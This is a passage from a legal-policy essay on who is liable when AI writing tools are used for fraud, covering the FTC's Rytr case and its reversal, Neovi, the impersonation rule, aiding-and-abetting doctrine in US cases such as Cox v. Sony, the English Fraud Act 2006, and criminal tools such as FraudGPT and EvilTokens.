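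A higher maximum sentence gives prosecutors more leverage when they ask a junior member of a gang to testify against its organisers, and it lets a judge deal with an exceptional case. But the maximum for wire fraud rarely limits a sentence, since each fraudulent email can be a separate count with a maximum of 20 years.

### Fraudsters nobody can find or sue

The main weakness of the user-only position for victims is that their right to sue may be worthless. The fraudster may be abroad under a false name, and the receiving account may belong to another victim, as in the Missouri property case. Even if the police identify the fraudster, the money may be gone.

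In variants A to C, the deployer may have a payment record, an email address and a connection log that can help identify the user, though these are less useful if the user paid with a stolen card or gave a false name. In variant D, no AI company has any such records.

Defenders of the user-only position reply that the remedy for weak enforcement is better enforcement, and that an AI company does not become guilty because the fraudster has disappeared. On this view, making AI companies pay would not deter fraudsters, who keep the money either way, and honest customers would bear the cost of poor policing through higher prices. Governments should instead focus on cooperation between police forces and faster freezing of payments. The FBI's record of getting banks to freeze stolen payments suggests that such efforts can be effective.

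The reply is convincing against a rule that would make an AI company pay whenever its tool is used in a fraud, however careful the company was. It is less convincing where the company was careless, for instance by ignoring repeated warnings about an account. The claim against the company then rests on its own conduct, and would do so even if the police caught every fraudster. Better enforcement is also slow and depends on countries that may not want to cooperate. Tripling the arrest rate Third Way gives for reported incidents would still leave more than 99% of them without an arrest. In the meantime, if only the fraudster is liable, the victim bears the losses unless a bank has to reimburse them.

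### Users who are careless rather than dishonest

Holding only the user liable works much better when the user is an ordinary business that made a mistake. Suppose a company selling food supplements asks a writing tool for product descriptions, and the text it gets back cites a clinical trial that never took place. The company publishes the text without checking it, and customers buy the product because of it.

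This is probably not fraud, because wire fraud requires an intention to defraud and the English offence requires dishonesty. The case is less clear if the owner knew that models invent facts and suspected that this trial was invented, since under the Fraud Act 2006 it is enough to know that a statement might be untrue. The prosecution would still have to prove that publishing it was dishonest.

Civil and regulatory liability are easier to establish. The FTC can act against a deceptive advertisement without proving that the advertiser meant to deceive. In England, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 entitles a buyer to damages for entering a contract because of a false statement, unless the seller proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A seller who relied on a model's unchecked output would struggle to prove that. The contributor to Issues in Science and Technology recommends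 that users evaluate AI-generated text before using it publicly, and a court could reasonably expect the same of a business.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that blaming the software does little to help a defendant. The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

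A trading business that uses an AI writing tool for fraud can usually be made to pay, because it has an address, a bank account and often insurance, and it cannot disappear without losing its customers. It may have trouble passing the loss on to the company that sold it the tool. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, warns that the standard terms for AI tools may expose users to liability if someone sues.

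## Liability of the company that sells the writing tool, and the Rytr case

The terms of service that protect the seller of a writing tool bind its customers, but not a stranger who receives a fraudulent email. If the recipient wants someone other than the fraudster to pay, the obvious candidate is the deployer, the company that sells the tool. It is usually a registered business that a court can reach, and it makes most of the choices that turn a general-purpose model into a product, such as which templates to offer, how to advertise them, what to charge and what to ask people who open an account. It is also often the only company that can tell that thousands of requests came from the same customer, because the developer may receive them without the customers' names.

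A small deployer can argue that it cannot retrain the model, which it rents from the company that trained it, and that it does not know how customers use the text after copying it. This is a good argument against a claim about one bad output. It is weaker against a claim about templates, advertising or accounts, which the deployer controls whatever its size. Even a company with three employees can count how many messages an account produces, although checking who its customers are costs money.

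US officials argued over these points at length in the case that the FTC brought against Rytr in 2024 and abandoned the following year.

### What Rytr sold

Rytr LLC sold a writing service with ready-made forms for 43 kinds of text, including emails, product descriptions and story plots. In April 2021 it added a form called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the user chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried" and a level of creativity, entered a name and a title, and received up to three draft reviews to copy. A free version limited the amount of text. Subscriptions cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 a month for unlimited text. The whole service brought in $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

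The FTC objected to how much the software made up. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. Another typed "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection" and received a testimonial written as if by a roofer who had used the company for over two years. The FTC concluded that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them.

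The FTC also objected to the volume of reviews. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers generated over 10,000 reviews each, 114 generated over 1,000 and 630 generated over 100. One subscriber generated hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in 13 named cities. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, or about 1,260 a day. At $29 a month, each of those reviews cost less than a tenth of a cent. Some may have been alternative versions of the same review, but even if each request produced three versions, the subscriber made over 400 requests a day.

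The lower figures are weaker evidence. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) pointed out that the FTC did not say how long the 630 subscribers took to write their reviews. A marketing agency could plausibly draft 100 reviews over three years.

### The settlement and its reversal

The FTC charged Rytr with two violations of section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency alleged that Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities of deception, and that selling the review service was unfair in itself. It published the complaint on 25 September 2024, with three commissioners in support and two dissenting.

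Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned the company from selling any service that was dedicated to generating consumer reviews, or was advertised or offered for that purpose. The order was to last at least 20 years and required no payment. It did not restrict the rest of the writing service.

In public comments before the settlement became final, Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, supported the case and described the tool as one designed to produce unlimited reviews from limited input. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC to go further and make Rytr restrict its output when a request was clearly meant for producing reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) refused, saying the ban was broad enough for the allegations. That answer made sense for Rytr but gave other deployers little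 guidance. A company can delete a review template, but the seller of an email assistant needs to know how closely it must watch its customers.

Critics from the technology industry, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the FTC was punishing a company merely for offering a service that others could misuse. The FTC answered that its case depended on the unlimited volume, the minimal input and the examples of heavy use. It had not concluded that everyone who offers a review generator breaks the law.

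The two dissenters' view prevailed on 22 December 2025, when the FTC voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. One of the votes came from Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and had since become chairman. The commission decided that the facts in the complaint, even if true, did not amount to a violation.

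No court ruled on either commission's reading of the law, because Rytr consented to the order and later to its removal. Holyoak had warned in 2024 that agencies can use settlements to advance theories that a court would reject. The same caution applies to the reversal. It shows how the present FTC reads section 5, but it does not bind a judge or a later commission.

### When supplying the means of deception breaks the law

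The means and instrumentalities doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company, had falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false. The court still held it responsible, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it listed three situations in which courts have accepted the doctrine and found that Rytr fitted none of them.

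One basis for liability is supplying deceptive material, as when a manufacturer gives retailers a misleading list price to pass on to shoppers. The 2024 majority's examples come close to this, because Rytr's software wrote the sentences about the dog's coat and about having used the roofer for two years. The 2025 commission answered that Rytr had not itself created deceptive marketing material, and that the complaint did not allege that any customer had published a false review. The first point is hard to accept, because the user had typed almost nothing. Holyoak's version is stronger. The user chose the tone and decided whether to edit or post the draft, which could not deceive anyone until someone else saw it.

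**Selling an inherently deceptive product.** The older cases concerned punch boards and push cards, devices made for shops to run illegal lotteries. The 2024 majority alleged that the review service, too, had little or no legitimate use. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the complaint if that were true. But he and the 2025 commission thought it plainly false, because an honest customer could start from the draft and correct it. Neither side offered evidence of how ordinary subscribers used the form. The majority counted the heavy users but didn't say how many light users there were, and the dissenters' honest reviewers were hypothetical.

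A seller can be liable for supplying a product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, will use it to deceive. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to another company. The clockmaker was liable because it knew the licensee was using the name to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's and did nothing. The 2025 commission accepted that Rytr's records of heavy use came closest to meeting this requirement, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone was using the reviews to deceive.

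The complaint did not establish whether anyone at Rytr had looked at the account with 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches, or whether a reasonable company in its position would have. A seller that looked would have had good reason to suspect fraud. This gap in the complaint was not a finding that Rytr was innocent, and a later case could allege both that someone looked and that a reasonable company would have.

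The standard of knowledge therefore matters. Ferguson began by requiring that the supplier "knows, or has reason to know" of the deception, but ended by saying the government must show the defendant "knew". The 2025 order uses the broader standard, which includes having reason to know. If only actual knowledge counted, a deployer could avoid liability by never examining its records.

### The unfairness test

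Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The defendant need not have made a false statement. The two commissions applied this test to the same facts.

| Part of the test | 2024 majority | 2025 commission |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Fake reviews would probably flood the market, misleading buyers and taking sales from honest firms | The complaint showed no actual or likely injury |
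| Not reasonably avoidable | Readers can hardly tell these reviews from real ones | Not discussed |
| Not outweighed by benefits | A service that generates unlimited false reviews has no legitimate benefits | Users can write reviews quickly, and the public gains from new tools |

The lack of evidence that the reviews were published weakened the 2024 majority's argument on injury, though perhaps less than its critics supposed. The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. A subscriber who generated tens of thousands of reviews of replica goods very likely meant to publish them. That inference is weak for a subscriber who generated a dozen, and the FTC had challenged the whole service, not just its sales to the heaviest users.

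The dispute over benefits depends on how the practice is defined. The majority considered only the review form. Holyoak also counted the convenience of one subscription that gave unlimited text across more than 40 forms, and suggested that even an inaccurate draft could be useful. For example, a dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduces shedding may remember that it increased it, and say so in the review.

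How the agency defines the practice would also largely decide a case about an email assistant. If the practice is selling the assistant, the benefits to honest customers probably far outweigh the harm done by a few fraudsters. But honest customers gain nothing if the practice is keeping an account open after learning that it is used to send false invoices. An agency that wants to win such a case should therefore define the practice narrowly.

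### Pencils and word processors

The 2025 commission adopted Ferguson's comparison of Rytr with the makers of pencils, printers, word processors and other tools that someone could use to create a false advertisement. He had argued that all of these makers would be breaking the law under the majority's theory.

The pencil comparison is a good argument against holding a seller liable just because its tool can be misused. It fits Rytr's review form less well, because a pencil adds no facts to what its owner writes. Rytr's software added the details that would have made the reviews persuasive: a shinier coat, an insurance claim and a career in roofing. A closer comparison would be a word processor with a "customer testimonial" button that filled the page with experiences the writer never had.

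Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr also kept records of its customers' use, detailed enough to show how many reviews each subscriber had generated, of which products and in which month. It must have counted characters to enforce the limits on its cheaper plans. Rytr could therefore have seen a pattern in a customer's use, which a pencil maker cannot do, but that does not mean it noticed one.

Ferguson accepted that a supplier of a product with lawful uses is liable if it knows about the deception, and presumably that would include a pencil maker. Comparing a writing tool to a pencil therefore leaves open how much a deployer must know about deception, and whether it must look for it.

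The argument is more persuasive for ordinary business email. In variant A of the example case, the user supplies the only false information that matters, the new bank details, and the assistant only makes the message polite. On that point the assistant is much like a word processor, though its seller may still be able to see the volume of messages.

Ferguson also argued that the majority's theory endangered free speech, because it would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word on the ground that someone might use it to write a fake review. This is a serious objection to banning a writing tool, but it has less force against requiring a company to close an account it knows is sending false invoices, since the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

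### The website that printed cheques

A federal appeals court had already held a company liable for providing a service with lawful uses that fraudsters abused. From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex.com, a website that let users create cheques and send them by post or email. According to *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), a user registered with a name and an email address, entered bank account details and named a payee. The site then produced a valid cheque, and if the user chose post, staff at a related company printed and mailed it. For most of those years, the site did not check whether the account belonged to the user.

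Qchex eventually froze over 13,750 user accounts for fraud. The users of those accounts had drawn nearly 155,000 cheques worth more than $402,750,000, over half the value of all cheques drawn through the site. The company received hundreds of letters and thousands of phone calls from consumers, banks and police. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC.

Qchex had a system for spotting unusual activity but hardly used it. In 2005 it began sending between three and twenty cents to a new user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount. This check did not cover emailed cheques or users who had set up their accounts earlier. It also verified only one bank account per user, so a fraudster with one genuine account could then use other people's.

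The court found the practice unfair without requiring proof that Qchex had actual knowledge of the harm. It was enough that Qchex's conduct contributed to the fraud and that the injury was a predictable consequence. Qchex's president had testified that the company expected fraudulent use from the beginning. Qchex argued that only its users created the cheques, because the software did nothing without their input. McKeown replied that, by that reasoning, a publisher could deny producing books because it cannot print them without an author's text.

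The publisher comparison suits a writing tool at least as well as the pencil does, and the 2025 commission did not discuss *Neovi*. But the two cases differ in ways that favour Rytr. Qchex produced a payment instrument that banks would accept and often delivered it to the victim, whereas Rytr gave its own customer a draft. The FTC had figures for cheques from frozen accounts and a record of complaints against Qchex, but no published reviews in the Rytr case. Qchex also offered few benefits to weigh against the harm, because large banks provided the same service more cheaply and securely. A good email assistant would offer much more benefit.

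A victim's claim for damages may fail because another tool would have served the fraudster just as well. But the court in *Neovi* also held that, under the FTC Act, it is no defence that someone else would have harmed the consumers anyway. A deployer could therefore defeat the victim's claim and still be liable to the regulator on the same facts.

That would do little for the victim. The trial court ordered Neovi to hand over its total revenue of $535,358, about $1 for every $750 of cheques from the frozen accounts. The FTC can no longer obtain such an order in the same way, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the trial court used does not authorise orders for money. The firm in the example case cannot sue under the FTC Act either, because only the FTC can enforce it. The firm would need a state consumer protection law that allows businesses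 to sue. Many of these laws follow the federal model, and McKeown notes that states commonly rely on federal decisions when interpreting them, so *Neovi* could still help the firm indirectly.

### The impersonation rule

The FTC can recover money more easily when a defendant breaks one of its formal rules. Its impersonation rule, issued in March 2024, prohibits posing as a government agency or a business. A fraudster who writes in a supplier's name breaks this rule, but the company that provided the writing tool does not, although the FTC tried twice to extend the rule to providers.

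The first version of the FTC's impersonation rule, from 2022, would have covered anyone who provided the means for impersonation. According to Ferguson, the FTC removed that part after commenters warned that it would impose strict liability on suppliers who knew nothing about the fraud. In March 2024, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) proposed a narrower version, covering only suppliers who knew or had reason to know that someone would use their goods or services for impersonation. Valuation Review, a trade publication, reported that the FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text.

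Technology companies and their trade associations objected that the proposal would force them to police misuse, cost more than the FTC had estimated and discourage useful products. Andreessen Horowitz attacked the "reason to know" standard in particular. On 26 December 2024, the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, that it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". The commission still had the majority that had approved the Rytr order ten days earlier, so the proposal had stalled before the change of administration.

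The FTC had argued that section 5 already prohibits supplying the means of deception, and that the new provision would not change what is legal. On that view, a deployer with reason to know of an impersonation scheme can still violate the FTC Act after the decision, but the agency has weaker remedies against it.

The FTC (2026) reopened the rule in September, this time to address the role of online platforms in promoting impersonation scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the notice, which is aimed at search engines, social media and marketplaces that profit from optimising other people's advertisements. The notice is not aimed at writing tools. Comments were due by 30 November, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*, and the FTC has not yet proposed any wording. For now, the rule does not make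 a deployer liable for a customer's false invoice.

### What should count for or against a deployer

The strongest fact against a deployer is a specific warning that it ignored. If a bank or a victim reports that an account is sending false invoices, the deployer can no longer claim it didn't know how its customer was using the text. Both *Neovi* and the 2025 commission's approach support liability if the deployer keeps serving that account.

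A template for writing in another company's name, or an advertisement promising messages indistinguishable from a real supplier's, is evidence of what the seller expected its customers to do. It also matters whether the tool invents the false details or only phrases what the user provides, and whether the deployer sends the message itself.

Volume is good evidence only when honest customers would not produce the same pattern. Tens of thousands of product descriptions may mean a large shop has updated its catalogue. An unlimited plan at a flat price proves little, because many honest services sell one.

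A court should count in the deployer's favour a small share of fraudulent use, safeguards that worked in practice and a quick response to reports. Qchex shows why having safeguards is not enough. A small company should not have to monitor use as closely as a large one does, but it should act on what it has been told.

The deployer should not be liable in variant A. Honest businesses make the same request every day, the product was not itself deceptive, and the deployer had no reason to suspect this customer. Refusing all such requests would inconvenience many honest users and barely hinder fraudsters.

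Variant B is harder because the user stated the fraudulent purpose, but probably only the software processed the request. Courts have not settled whether a company has reason to know something that none of its staff has read. A single failure of a filter that usually works should not be enough to make the deployer liable. The case for liability is much stronger if the deployer's own tests or earlier complaints had shown that the assistant regularly helped users who announced a fraud, and the deployer sold the product unchanged. The deployer then had reason to expect the harm, even without knowing about this user.

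Variant C is the strongest case against the deployer. The Rytr complaint lacked a published text and a victim, while here the firm received the email and lost 60,000. The remaining step is to prove that the deployer had reason to know of the fraud. The account's 4,000 notices form a pattern with few innocent explanations. A bookkeeping service might write for many clients, but thousands of them would rarely change banks at once, and the deployer could ask the service for proof.

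The deployer could still avoid liability because of timing. Generating 4,000 messages would take about three days at the pace of the subscriber who ordered the replica reviews, and an automated account could do it in hours. Even a careful deployer might not have stopped the firm's email if it was among the first hundred, but the deployer should be liable if the email was among the last hundred or was sent after the deployer had received a complaint.

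## When supplying a tool counts as helping a fraud

The FTC can act against a company that merely had reason to know that a customer was using its product to deceive people. Holding the company liable for the fraud itself usually requires proving more. A person who helps someone else commit a wrong may be liable for aiding and abetting it. Copyright law, where many disputes about technology companies have arisen, has a similar rule called contributory liability.

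Every such rule must specify what the supplier had to know or want. There are four main candidates:

| Standard | What the claimant must prove | Effect on the seller of an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The supplier wanted the wrong to succeed | Liable if it promotes the assistant for sending false invoices |
| Knowledge of a particular wrong | The supplier knew what this customer was doing | Liable if it keeps serving an account that it knows is sending false invoices |
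| General knowledge | The supplier knew that some customers do wrong | Liable for almost any fraud, because every seller of a popular assistant knows this |
| Reason to know | A reasonable supplier would have realised what this customer was doing | Liable if it missed plain signs, even if none of its staff noticed them |

US courts have consistently refused to hold a supplier liable for helping a fraud merely because it knew that some customers would use its tool that way. They have found it much harder to decide whether a supplier is liable when it knows that a particular customer is committing fraud.

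### The US cases before 2026

Direct Sales was a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate, who distributed it illegally. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction. The Court relied on the combination of the volume of sales, the warnings and the company's sales methods, and did not hold that large orders alone would have been enough.

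In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the four major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that they did not object to it.

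Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films illegally. The software also had lawful uses, so the companies relied on the Betamax decision. They lost in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), because the Court held that a company that promotes its product for infringement is liable even if the product has lawful uses. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had closed after losing in court. They had not tried to filter out infringing files, and their advertising income rose with use. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

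The next two cases were about violence, but the Court decided them on general principles of aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money but failed to remove its accounts. A federal statute lets US victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court read the statute as requiring conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrong. The claim failed because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user.

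In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued seven US gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most claims against gun makers for criminal misuse of their products, and Mexico tried to use an exception by arguing that the manufacturers had aided dealers' unlawful sales. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces the three principles that Justice Kagan drew from earlier cases:

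- A claimant normally has to identify the specific wrongs that the defendant helped with. A claim about a whole category of crime requires proof of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" assistance.
- Failing to stop a crime is rarely enough unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.
- Ordinary business that occasionally happens to help a criminal is unlikely to count.

The second principle leaves room for legislators. A statute that required AI companies to act on reports of fraud could create the missing duty.

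The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico did not name the dealers it accused. A developer is similarly remote from the crime when its model reaches the fraudster through another company's product.

### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications, an internet access provider, had been told which accounts were causing trouble. In 2013 and 2014 record companies sent it over 163,000 notices identifying connections that people were using to share music illegally. According to Ochoa, Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings and could end with the loss of the account. Over the two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

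A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory liability. It reasoned that the jury could infer intent because Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular subscribers and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. One is to show inducement, where the provider actively encouraged infringement, for example through its marketing. The other is to show that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant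 lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but rejected limiting liability to two routes. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a third. It requires intent to help the wrong succeed, but a court can sometimes infer that intent when the defendant knows harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. Cox did not know enough to support that inference, because a notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served a hospital, a university residence or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers.

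The decision interprets copyright law. The majority relied on the Copyright Act's lack of any rule on secondary liability and on copyright's historical links with patent law, and neither reason applies to fraud. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomes the ruling as protection for AI developers but accepts that it creates no general intent requirement for intermediaries. The ruling therefore does not change consumer protection law, including the *Neovi* decision on the website that printed cheques, and it does not bind state courts deciding state tort claims. Many states allow claims for aiding and abetting fraud, usually on proof of actual knowledge and substantial assistance.

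Even within intellectual property law, the reach of *Cox* is uncertain. The Supreme Court held in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982) that a supplier is liable under trademark law if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that standard. The outcome could affect payment fraud cases, because a fraudster who poses as a firm's supplier may also misuse that supplier's trademark. But the trademark claim would belong to the impersonated supplier, not to the firm that paid the false invoice.

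*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* may therefore be more useful to an AI company defending a fraud claim. Those decisions also interpret federal statutes, but they draw on common-law principles that state courts share.

### The English offences of possessing and supplying

Section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* leads to a similar result. It makes supplying an article an offence if the supplier either knows that it is designed or adapted for fraud or intends it to be used for fraud. These alternatives roughly match tailoring and purpose. Only the first requires an article designed or adapted for fraud, although Solicitors Journal describes the offence as always requiring one. Supplying an ordinary email assistant is therefore an offence if the supplier intends the customer to commit fraud with it, but knowing that some customers will misuse it is not enough.

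The offence carries up to ten years in prison and covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article. A seller can therefore be guilty before anyone buys or uses the tool. Under section 12, a director or manager who consented to the company's offence or connived at it is also guilty.

Section 6 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess an article for use in fraud. It does not mention a state of mind, but the Home Office's explanatory notes say that the prosecution must prove a general intention that someone will use the article for some fraud. The notes also say that electronic "articles" include draft letters for advance-fee frauds, in which the victim pays upfront for a reward that never comes. A false invoice email saved on the fraudster's computer would count.

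The text an assistant generates may also be an "article", because the Act defines the term to include "data held in electronic form". A prosecutor could then argue that the company supplied a fraudulent document as well as a general tool. The argument would probably fail unless someone at the company knew what the text was for.

English law has a broader offence for people who do know. Under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime, believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will assist it. The prosecution need not prove that the person wanted the crime to succeed, although acting reasonably is a defence. A manager who knows a customer is sending false invoices and supplies more of them is at greater risk under section 45 than under section 7.

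Civil law is less helpful to the victim. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords held that a company selling twin-deck cassette recorders was not liable for its customers' illegal copying, even though it knew many of them would do it.

### Tools sold for fraud

In 2023 sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots called WormGPT and FraudGPT for phishing and other crimes. The case against these suppliers is clear, because the advertisements are evidence of purpose in any legal system and an offer to supply is enough under section 7.

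Under the *Cox* test, inducement would be easier to prove than tailoring. Some criminal products are general-purpose models with altered instructions, and a chatbot that writes fraudulent invoices can usually write genuine ones too, so the seller could claim that the product has lawful uses. That claim is hardly credible for a product called FraudGPT, but a court that relied on the advertising to find inducement would not need to decide whether it was true.

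No prosecution for selling WormGPT or FraudGPT appears to have been reported. The closest English case concerns EvilTokens, a service launched in February 2026 and sold on Telegram for $1,500 plus $500 a month. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that the service helped criminals break into email accounts, searched the inboxes for invoices and people who handled payments, and drafted messages impersonating trusted contacts. Microsoft linked it to over 12,000 compromised inboxes.

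In September 2026 London police arrested two alleged operators on suspicion of money laundering and making articles for use in fraud, the offence in section 7. Police have released both on bail. If prosecutors charge them, the case could show how English courts apply the section to an AI tool.

A US court has sentenced the operator of another AI tool, a website that generated fake identity documents rather than text. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a Manhattan judge considered the year the operator had already spent in jail sufficient punishment.

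EvilTokens used several AI models, and OpenAI helped Microsoft disrupt it. Its operators' purpose does not make the developers of those models accomplices. A developer's position would be different if it learned what such a customer was selling and kept supplying the model.

Criminals could buy ready-made text before AI made it cheap. RaccoonO365, a phishing kit that Microsoft disrupted in September 2025, included text for fraudulent emails and let subscribers enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day. Microsoft says in *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) that customers often move to another service when one closes, but it believes that sustained pressure raises the cost and risk of the business. Prosecuting sellers of criminal tools is therefore worthwhile, but it would not stop fraudsters from turning to an ordinary AI assistant.

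### The dispute over the intent rule

The case for requiring intent is that a company can know in advance what it must not do, which is promote its product for crime or build one that is useful for little else. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend *Cox* on this ground. Justice Sotomayor had objected that under the majority's rule an internet provider would escape liability even if a customer announced a plan to pirate music. Cotropia and Gibson accept this but reply that the same is true of the power company and the shop that sells network cables. Ochoa, who would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, agrees that the majority's rule is clear and should be fairly easy to apply.

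The tailoring test may be harder to apply when a product has several parts. Rytr's writing service as a whole had obvious lawful uses, but whether its review template had any was disputed. A court would have to decide whether the "service" was the whole product or just the template.

A rule based on actual knowledge can discourage a company from examining its accounts, because what it finds may make it liable. Critics raise the same objection to an intent rule, where it is weaker. Under the *Cox* majority's rule, knowledge makes little difference to liability, so a company has no legal reason either to avoid examining its accounts or to act on what it finds. Sotomayor complained that internet providers now face no realistic risk of liability, whatever they know about their users.

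Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a supplier that avoids learning about a fraud can still be treated as knowing about it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as having knowledge if it believed there was a high probability of a fact and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A supplier that deletes a fraud report unread might meet this test, but one that never sets up a monitoring system probably would not, because the Court held that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

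An AI company is better able to notice misuse than Cox was. Cox carried traffic without reading it, whereas a company that runs an assistant on its own computers receives every request in full and generates the reply. The company can usually connect a request to an account. It can also refuse one request while answering the next, whereas Cox's most effective sanction was to cut a whole household off from the internet. Lyons argues that *Cox* should protect providers even when they have a continuing relationship with their customers. Ochoa criticizes the majority for not considering how selling a video recorder differs from serving a known customer month after month.

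But a company can receive a request without understanding it, and its employees don't read most requests. Close monitoring would also expose honest customers' correspondence. In *Taamneh* the Court regarded the platforms' recommendation algorithms as passive because they treated ISIS material like any other content. An AI company could argue the same about a model that answers everyone, but the argument would be weaker because companies train their models to respond differently to requests that mention a crime.

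The comparison with an internet provider is therefore fair when the request looks innocent, but poor when staff know that an account belongs to a fraudster, because the company can then stop supplying the texts with little effect on anyone else. In that situation, knowledge of the particular fraud, including wilful blindness, seems a better test than purpose alone.

Where liability depends on a company's purpose, the evidence may come from inside the company. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises AI companies that courts will look at product design, marketing and internal messages. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which studies child sexual abuse images rather than fraud, also finds that a system's properties affect how easily prosecutors can prove the provider's intent or knowledge.

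### The tests applied to the example case

In variant A, neither the deployer nor the developer has aided the fraud under any of these tests, because neither had reason to suspect this user.

Variant B closely resembles Sotomayor's example of a customer who announces a plan to pirate music. If a court borrowed the *Cox* majority's rule, the deployer would not be liable, because it neither promoted the assistant for fraud nor tailored it to fraud. On Sotomayor's approach, a court could infer the deployer's intent from an identifiable user's stated purpose, but the claimant would still have to show that the deployer knew of that purpose. A court is unlikely to find such knowledge if only software processed the request. If an employee read the conversation and let the user continue, the deployer could face a civil claim for aiding the fraud in many US states and prosecution under the Serious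 Crime Act in England.

The account in variant C produced 4,000 emails, a volume as suspicious as Dr Tate's morphine orders. *Direct Sales* would be a close precedent if a bank had complained about the account and the deployer's sales staff had then offered the account's owner a discount for heavier use. If nobody at the company looked at the account, the claim would probably fail under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, no matter how odd the pattern was. The FTC could still argue that the deployer had reason to know about the fraud.

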